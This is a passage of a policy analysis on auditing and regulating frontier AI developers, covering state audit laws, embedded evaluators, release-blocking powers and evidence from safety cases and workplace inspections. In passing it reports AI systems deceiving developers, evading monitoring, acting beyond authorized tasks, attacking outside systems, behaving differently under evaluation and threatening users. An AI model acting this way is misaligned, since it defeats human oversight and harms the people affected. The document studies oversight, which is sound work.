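The study didn't assign inspections at random, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Its findings suggest that closer inspection would probably help under SB 53, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections. Any legal duty also carries a threat of punishment, so a framework that a developer writes only because the law requires it may be a poorer guide to its conduct than one it volunteered in 2023. Documents that companies write themselves are also least likely to change the companies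 that most need to change.

### A safety case that changed nothing

In some industries, a company has to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The risk reports that frontier AI developers publish have a similar purpose. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is a well-documented example of how such a process can lose its substance.

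On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished the aircraft's safety case 18 months earlier. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

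Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led that inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. But the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and writing the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

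BAE Systems left many of the hazards on its list open or unclassified and didn't tell its customer how many. The project's independent adviser, the defense company QinetiQ, endorsed the work even though it sent nobody who had read BAE's reports to a crucial meeting. There was also a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod while the safety case was still unfinished. The 2006 fire probably started when fuel touched the same kind of pipe.

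The aircraft was already in service, and nobody seems to have used the safety case to decide whether it should keep flying. In a 2017 lecture, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave said that building a safety case can be tedious or rewarding, depending on the attitude of the people building it. Although a law can't require a good attitude, it can make a decision depend on the safety case. In a speech to the oil and gas industry, he recalled that many of the 84 recommendations in his review aimed to clarify responsibilities and simplify procedures. The government accepted almost all of them.

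An example like this can't show how often safety cases work, because inquiries are held after crashes, not when a safety case prevents one. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies that found little evidence of how well safety cases work as a regulatory tool, even though industries such as petrochemicals have long used them.

### The first AI audit laws

Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, and neither California nor New York law has a similar requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the text the Illinois General Assembly passed, neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer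 may require auditors to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Once the auditor delivers its report, the developer has 30 days to make a redacted version public, along with a summary.

Illinois's rules for selecting and paying auditors are closer to the system that failed in Gujarat than to the one that worked. Larkfield would choose its auditor, pay it and decide whether to hire it again. Illinois also lacks some of the safeguards that failed in Gujarat, where auditors had to be certified and to rotate. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points out that the state has no license or registry for these auditors and no board to discipline them.

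Illinois does have the advantage that the public can read at least part of each report. The auditors of a few famous companies may also have more reputation to lose than a firm that inspects textile factories. But reputation isn't a complete safeguard, since Arthur Andersen was one of the best-known accounting firms in the world when it approved Enron's books.

Illinois could copy the random rechecks fairly easily. Suppose Larkfield's auditor verifies 50 claims and a second team, chosen by the state, repeats ten of them at random. If the auditor made up one result, the second team has a 20% chance of testing that claim. If the auditor made up five, the chance of testing at least one is about 69%. Rechecks would work well for test scores and access logs, which a second team can reproduce, but less well for judgments such as whether the senior safety staff have real authority, because two honest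 auditors might disagree.

The scope of the Illinois audit is also narrow. Josephine Schwab (2026), in *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective*, wants New York to require four kinds of outside assessment: checking that a developer follows its framework, repeating its tests of what the model can do, attacking its safeguards, and judging whether the framework is good enough. Illinois requires only the first of these, along with a review of internal controls.

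Schwab considers the judgment about the framework the most important of the four and the hardest to put into practice, because it has no authoritative standard. She would impose the duty immediately and let regulators write minimum criteria later. That would reduce the risk of premature standardization, but in the first few years two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same framework.

California has started with the auditors instead. In 2026 it enacted a version of SB 813, the certification bill that had failed the year before, and a companion law, AB 1405. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) describes both laws. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for organizations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting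 AI audits. The coalition testified on the California bills, so it isn't a neutral observer. Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing law.

Registration in California becomes mandatory on January 1, 2029, and the state's new laws don't yet require anyone to audit a model, as de Boer notes in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. So Illinois will require audits a year before California's registry is fully working. The first Illinois auditors may set habits, good or bad, that later become part of California's standards.

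None of these laws takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. Anthropic suggested something closer to the Gujarat design in a mid-2026 policy proposal. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company wanted a system to rate and assign evaluators so that developers couldn't pick the most lenient one. Anthropic's later draft bill didn't go that far.

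### Evaluators inside the company

A yearly audit comes too late to influence most of the decisions it examines. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed instead that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators, from organizations such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

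Anthropic's own safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Without waiting for its competitors, Anthropic adopted a plan to give outside evaluators access to the company, which Nolan describes as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the work had begun by November, and he proposes legislation on both audits and embedded evaluators.

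Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), a Scientific American article, reports several objections from specialists. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, but he also expects evaluators who have a desk in the office and join the staff for Friday drinks to find it hard to criticize their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

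Chiodo's two concerns are hard to satisfy together, because evaluators can't learn much from the staff without getting to know them. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, as would having a second team outside the company recheck some of their findings.

Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But in 2009, a review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned from the finance professor David Beim found its supervisors too deferential to the banks. Those supervisors worked for an authority that could order a bank to change course, whereas an evaluator from METR can publish its findings or leave but can't give Anthropic orders.

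Anthropic would also keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it could not redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has already given up on safety. Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. Some redactions are unavoidable, because a full report could explain how to steal a model or misuse it. A public official who could read the full text could settle disputes about the other redactions, but the Illinois law entitles the state only to a redacted report.

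There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting that gives little guidance on how to test a frontier model. Few people are qualified to do the work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and the developers want to hire the same people. Models may also behave differently when they recognize an evaluator.

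These are good reasons to doubt that embedded evaluators alone would be enough, but weaker reasons to do without them. An evaluator who is too friendly with the staff may still notice a disabled monitor that a visitor reading documents once a year would miss.

### Can the result stop a release?

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It shelved the release because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* of September 28. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

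This process was voluntary, and it changed an important decision. After the GPT-4o failure of April 2025, OpenAI promised to let testers' concerns block a launch, and the GPT-6.1 decision suggests that it took its alignment tests seriously.

But the case doesn't show that a legal mandate would have had the same effect. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and could have relaxed it. It made the decision about two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when another incident would have been especially damaging. Outsiders also don't know whether other models failed a test and went on sale anyway.

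The case also does not show that laws are unnecessary. OpenAI may have acted partly out of fear of lawsuits or new regulation, and a competitor with less to fear might have released the model.

A law could easily require the same tests without making a model's release depend on the results. If the law required Larkfield only to test for deception and publish the result, Larkfield could publish a terrible result and release the model the same day. If the law set a pass mark, Larkfield could train the model to pass the test, so regulators would need questions that companies can't see in advance.

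A middle course would require Larkfield to set its own standard before testing and show the results to an outsider before release. If a model failed, a named executive would have to explain in writing any decision to release it. Larkfield could still make a bad decision, but there would be a record that a court or regulator could use.

None of the three state laws lets an auditor or official block a release because a model is unsafe. Illinois and California let a developer publish its risk summary on the day the model comes out, so outsiders may not see the results until it is too late to object. The audit comes even later, and if Larkfield releases a model in February 2028 and receives its audit report in December, it may have replaced the model by then.

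Other governments have more power. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and Chinese regulators can refuse a filing before a public service launches.

### Finding out when a check was wrong

In Gujarat, the engineers' measurements showed which auditors had been wrong. For AI, real incidents can show some of the auditors' mistakes. If an auditor approves Larkfield's monitoring in March and the company's agents evade it in May, someone should investigate what the auditor missed.

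Illinois makes it difficult for outsiders to compare a developer's incidents with its audits. It exempts developers' incident reports from public-records requests, and the annual state report that starts in 2029 will cover incidents only in anonymized and aggregated form. Officials could make the comparison, but the law doesn't require them to. Many incidents would also go unreported, because Illinois treats losses of control as narrowly as SB 53 does. However, its definition of an incident also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to evade monitoring and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

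California and Illinois both ban materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. In Illinois the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). For a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. These penalties apply to developers, not to an auditor who signs a false report, though other laws against fraud might cover the auditor. Gujarat's auditors already risked losing their certification for false reports, but many weren't deterred until someone repeated their measurements.

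Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 17% of the frauds it studied at large American companies, while auditors exposed 10%. Safety failures differ from fraud, but they can be just as hard to see from outside.

Illinois requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and bans retaliation against "covered employees" who report violations. That term includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that Larkfield had switched off a monitor might not be covered.

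### What current law provides

| Condition | Evidence | Does current law provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent selection and pay | Strong but from another field. False reports of compliance fell by about 80% in Gujarat, as part of a package of changes. | No. Illinois bans shared financial interests and fees that depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays its auditor. |
| Access to staff and systems | Mostly expert opinion, such as Chiodo's. The Nimrod's adviser had access to reports and still missed the danger. | Partly. Illinois guarantees access to materials but doesn't mention staff or models. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are voluntary. |
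| Power to stop a release | Two cases. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests, while the Nimrod kept flying on the strength of a poor safety case. | Not in California, New York or Illinois. The European Commission and Chinese regulators have such powers. |
| Checks against incidents | Moderate. Repeated measurements exposed false audits in Gujarat, and the Nimrod team missed the warning from a burst pipe. | Barely. The states require reports of some serious incidents, but Illinois doesn't require anyone to compare them with audits. |
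| Penalties for false statements | Mixed. Penalties on paper failed in Gujarat, while Short and Toffel found that companies kept more promises under close surveillance. | Yes for developers in California and Illinois, though the amounts are small for large companies. Illinois sets no penalty for auditors. |
| Protected whistleblowers | Indirect. Employees exposed more corporate frauds than auditors did. | Partly. California and Illinois protect some safety staff. New York's legislators removed this protection from the RAISE Act. |

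## Is an imperfect requirement better than none?

Requiring companies to plan, report and accept inspections is probably better than requiring nothing. Studies of factories and other workplaces suggest that such rules can reduce harm even when they leave companies a lot of freedom. A requirement to use a particular training method is harder to defend, because its value depends on what developers would have done anyway and on how soon the legislature would replace the requirement.

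### Reasons to act early

A company that delays a release for safety testing loses sales if its competitors don't delay too. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, and its only rival are about to release similar models. Two extra months of testing would save each company $20 million in avoided accidents. If Larkfield delays alone, it loses $40 million in sales as many customers go to the rival. If both companies delay, customers have nowhere else to go, and each company loses only $10 million. Larkfield will therefore skip the testing if it has the choice, but it should welcome a law that makes both companies do it. Even if the required tests were so crude that they saved each company only $12 million, both would be better off than with no law.

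Competitive pressure doesn't always override safety concerns, as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra showed. But that decision came soon after a public disaster, and a safety policy that depends on recent disasters is inadequate.

Regulators also learn by regulating. Officials who have read many vague risk reports will know better what to require in the next version of the law. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford policy brief (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), notes that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs choose government jobs and gives this as a reason to doubt ambitious schemes. The shortage is also a reason to start with a modest scheme, since an agency with no AI duties has little to offer a specialist.

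Finally, legislators can tighten a weak rule. Illinois took California's template and added a yearly audit less than a year after California's law passed. But a weak rule can also encourage other states to do less, as it did in New York, which moved toward the California compromise from a stricter starting point.

### Did weak rules work in other industries?

During the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws to reduce toxic chemicals. The laws required each factory to review its production and write its own goals and procedures for reducing risk, but set no pollution limits and specified no technology. SB 53 similarly has developers write their own safety frameworks. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 plants and found that those under the new laws cut their toxic releases more than the others did. They were also more likely to change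 their production to create less waste. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds relative to similar plants elsewhere.

The factories reported these releases themselves, which makes the figure less certain. Suppose a plant must report a chemical only if it uses at least 10,000 pounds a year. If it cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, all its releases of that chemical disappear from the data, although it still pollutes almost as much. Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the project that produced Bennear's study, say such thresholds may account for up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts. The 40% applies to the state's raw decline, not to Bennear's comparison between plants, but the same error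 could have inflated her result.

Other programs of this kind had smaller effects. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal scheme and agreed to improve their management and meet environmental goals. They did pollute less, but many of their improvements came before the scheme began in 1998. Coglianese and Nash found that the programs they reviewed had effects ranging from clearly positive to nonexistent. They think governments should use such rules more often but not rely mainly on them for environmental protection, partly because the biggest improvements usually need large investments that firms won't make just because they have to write a plan.

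The evidence for inspections is better. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 employers in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar employers it hadn't picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval: about 2% to over 15%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put employers out of business.

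The study wasn't quite a randomized experiment, because the researchers didn't know which employers had been in the draw and had to build their own comparison group by matching industry and region. For that reason, the U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the causal evidence as moderate.

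The same three researchers later studied a true lottery, in which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose among 13,251 of the country's most dangerous workplaces. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by only 3% over about four years, according to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. The 3% figure probably understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited about a quarter of the others. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries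 over five years, a 9% reduction.

An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. By the more cautious estimate, each one prevented 0.8 injuries, at a cost of $4,250 per injury. The later estimate is about $1,400 per injury. Neither figure includes the employer's costs. Johnson and colleagues also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces more carefully. They could work this out only because the agency had run an imperfect program for years, which supports the claim that weak rules produce information.

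These results don't apply directly to frontier AI, partly because workplace inspectors can recognize a hazard such as an unguarded saw, and workplace injuries are common enough to count. More importantly, none of these studies tested a requirement to use a particular method.

American rules on toxic air pollution come closer. According to *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, a study of those rules, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated only a few toxic air pollutants in the 20 years after 1970. In 1990 Congress told it to switch to standards based on available technology. The new rules covered far more of industry, but plants in petroleum refining, pharmaceuticals and wood furniture made little or no additional reduction in their emissions in response.

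### Reasons to wait

Guha and colleagues warn that a rule can fail even when everyone obeys it. In one kind of failure, which they call regulatory mismatch, the rule doesn't fit the harm. Their example is the federal guideline under which employers try to hire protected groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the majority. If software applies the guideline strictly, the guideline starts to resemble a hiring quota, which discrimination law disfavors. The other kind is value conflict, where pursuing one goal undermines another. An agency that protects privacy by collecting as little personal data as possible may lack the data on race and sex it needs to check for bias.

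A human-feedback requirement would be mismatched if the danger came from agents with too much access to files, since better training data wouldn't remove that access. It would also create a value conflict with privacy if the most useful feedback came from real users' conversations, because raters would have to read them.

Guha and colleagues suggest asking whether compliance is possible and whether it would reduce the harm without worsening others. They point out that federal agencies struggled to meet even a simple requirement to list their uses of AI. Some dangers may also call for a different law. To make bioterrorism harder, for instance, a government might do better to regulate the laboratories that could make a pathogen than the chatbot that might describe one.

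An imperfect requirement can also create false reassurance. Legislators may turn to other issues because they believe they have dealt with alignment, and customers who see a compliance certificate may stop asking questions. Ben Green made a similar criticism of rules on human oversight of government algorithms.

A requirement can also slow down safety research that it doesn't forbid. A large training run is already risky, and a developer can tolerate only so much uncertainty in one project. If officials might reject an unfamiliar safety technique, the developer may choose a familiar one. In medicine, approved treatments can lag years behind the research. If approved safety techniques lagged as badly, the law could make the most dangerous models less safe.

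Under a licensing law, a developer needs permission to start a large training run, so every new safety technique has to wait for approval along with the rest of the project. Supporters of regulation find it far-fetched that a law would hold back safety techniques, because it is hard to think of one that a regulator would want to ban, but licensing delays them without a ban. A power to stop dangerous releases would cause much less delay if officials used it rarely. The objection is therefore quite strong against approved lists of methods but weak against emergency powers.

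### Should lawmakers wait for more evidence?

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report describes the choice between acting too early and acting too late as the "evidence dilemma". Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma, because the law makes companies produce evidence that can inform later laws. They add that, since the law passed, risks that were hypothetical in 2025 have been documented, including models that exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and got into outside databases without permission.

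Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, saying that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. That year, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get.

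Companies hold much of the evidence and decide what to release. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because a plaintiff may later find the document. So a legislature that waits for evidence may be waiting for documents that companies have no reason to write.

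A clean record can mislead too. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster. That record was weak evidence of safety, because even with a 28% chance of failure per launch, a shuttle would have about a 5% chance of nine successes in a row.

Casper and colleagues describe how tobacco and fossil-fuel interests called for more research to put off regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They also point out that five of the 17 researchers didn't disclose in their article that they had ties to AI or technology companies. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong.

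Their main answer distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They accept that poor evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but not a process rule, because process rules can supply the missing evidence. They list 15 goals, most of them duties to document something, such as registering models, reporting incidents and commissioning outside risk assessments. One goal would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers, so that standards of good practice could rise without a new statute.

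Casper and colleagues answer two objections to the list. The first is that it would burden developers. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding items. The second is that the information would lead to stricter laws. They reply that this would happen only if lawmakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

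This argument is convincing for reporting duties, but not for a required training method. By the paper's definition, a law requiring RLHF would count as process regulation, since it limits how developers work. Yet it would have few of the advantages the paper claims for process rules. It would produce little information about risk, and it would commit all developers to one technical method before there was enough evidence to choose one.

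The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Rishi Bommasani was the first author of the 2024 article and then helped lead the writing of California's expert report. There, he and his colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence, and they count simulations and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much a government should commit itself to before the reports come in.

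To produce evidence, a law must also require the right information. SB 53's reporting duty didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, the most informative AI accident of 2026, because nobody was hurt.

### A four-year model

Some made-up numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a required method removes 10 units of risk a year. After two years, researchers find a method that removes 30 a year, but the law delays its adoption by two more years. Over the four years, the requirement removes 4 × 10 = 40 units.

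Without the law, developers adopt nothing for the first two years. They then adopt the better method with probability v, which removes an expected 2 × 30 × v = 60v units. The law does better if 60v is less than 40, which means v is below two-thirds.

The result is sensitive to the delay. If the law holds back the better method for d years, where d is between 0 and 2, and then requires it, the total is

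10(2 + d) + 30(2 − d) = 80 − 20d.

With a delay of one year, the law removes 60 units. Without the law, developers could remove at most 60 units, even if they were certain to adopt the better method. In this model, a law that legislators can update within a year therefore never does worse than no law.

False reassurance weakens the case for the law. Suppose people relax other precautions because of the law, which adds back c units of risk in every year that the old method remains compulsory. The total then falls to 80 − 20d − c(2 + d). The table gives the value of v below which the law is still the better choice.

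| Delay caused by the law | No false reassurance | 3 units a year | 6 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always wins | Always wins | Always wins |
| One year | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Two years | 67% | 47% | 27% |

The delay matters even more over a longer period. Without a law, developers would remove an expected 240v units over ten years. A law that catches up after two years removes 220, so it does better if v is below 92%. A law that never changes removes only 100 and does better only if v is below 42%. Password expiry rules persisted for many years after evidence emerged against them, which suggests that a law that never changes is a realistic case.

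The later years should also count for more if models become more dangerous. If the last two of the four years count double, the law gets 60 units and the alternative gets 120v, so the threshold drops from two-thirds to one-half.

The most doubtful assumption is that developers would do nothing at first. In 2023, the leading developers already used RLHF because it made their products better. If developers would use the basic method without a law, they would remove 20 units in the first two years. In the last two years, they would remove 60 if they adopted the better method and 20 if they didn't. The expected total is 40 + 40v, where v is the probability that they adopt the better method. That is always at least the 40 units removed under the law. So a method requirement makes most sense for safeguards that companies avoid because they cost money and don't help sales.

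For that kind of safeguard, v may well be low. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, three of seven companies (43%) reported substantive testing, which is below two-thirds. However, one year's count of what companies reported is a very rough guide to what they would adopt later.

### Disclosure, results or an expiry date

A legislature doesn't have to choose between a fixed method and nothing. The next table compares three compromises with those two options, and it needs some further assumptions:

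- Disclosure alone removes 2 units a year by embarrassing the worst companies, and raises v by 10 percentage points.
- A rule about results lets developers switch methods immediately, which would be worth 80 units with a perfect test. Gaming and measurement errors waste 40% of that.
- A method requirement with an expiry date lapses after two years, just as the better method appears.

| Policy | Units removed if v = 30% | If v = 50% | If v = 90% |
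|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 18 | 30 | 54 |
| Required method, two-year delay | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Disclosure first | 32 | 44 | 68 |
| Required results | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Required method that expires | 38 | 50 | 74 |

All three compromises beat having no law when v is 30% or 50%. The ordinary method requirement never comes first. Different assumptions would change the order, and little research shows which are right. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* says that claims about the merits of different types of regulation are too often anecdotal.

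Disclosure first is the policy closest to what Guha and colleagues recommend. They would begin with incident reports and government-supervised outside audits, because officials can learn about risks from both without a large new agency. The best-known precedent is the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires American factories to publish their toxic emissions so that neighbors can put pressure on them. Bui and Mayer, in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, note that reported releases fell by 43% between 1988 and 1999. Other laws and reporting thresholds probably account for some of that decline. Public pressure may also be weaker on AI developers, because few chatbot users will ever read a developer's safety framework, while a factory's neighbors have an obvious reason to care about its emissions.

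Requiring results avoids lock-in, but somebody has to be able to measure them. According to Stavins and Miller, required planning is likely to be more cost-effective than other rules when the companies differ greatly, the risk is hard to measure, the regulator would otherwise need a lot of information, and nobody is sure how large the risk is. Catastrophic AI risk fits these conditions well, except the first, since there are only a handful of frontier developers. It therefore makes sense to require results for common harms and planning with outside checks for rare disasters. Legislators should also know which kind of rule they are passing. According to an article in The Regulatory Review, people sometimes call required management systems "performance-based", although such rules specify what a company must do rather than what it must achieve. SB 53's requirement for safety frameworks is a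 rule of this kind.

The expiring requirement does well in the table partly because its timing is perfect. If no better method had appeared and developers had dropped the old one when the law lapsed, it would have removed only 20 units, half as much as a permanent requirement. If the legislature had renewed it without looking at the evidence, it would have removed 40 units, the same as a permanent requirement. An expiry date is useful only if someone is responsible for checking beforehand whether a better method exists.

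### What each side would have to give up

People who want to require a method now must assume that developers wouldn't adopt it on their own. If competition and fear of lawsuits would spread it anyway, they would have to drop the requirement or show that the legislature could revise it within about a year. They can't cite Bennear or Levine and colleagues for support, because a factory's duty to plan and an inspector's visit both allow methods to change.

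Their opponents' objection about lock-in depends on revision being slow. If an agency could replace a required method within a year, that objection would fail, however quickly developers innovate. The case against the law would then depend on false reassurance, which nobody has measured for AI, or on the law's cost, which the model leaves out.

People who want more evidence before passing a law assume that it will arrive without one, and before the damage is severe. This is the weakest of the three premises, because companies hold so much of the evidence and have legal reasons not to write it down. Someone who dropped this premise could still oppose compulsory RLHF, but would have little reason left to oppose compulsory incident reports.
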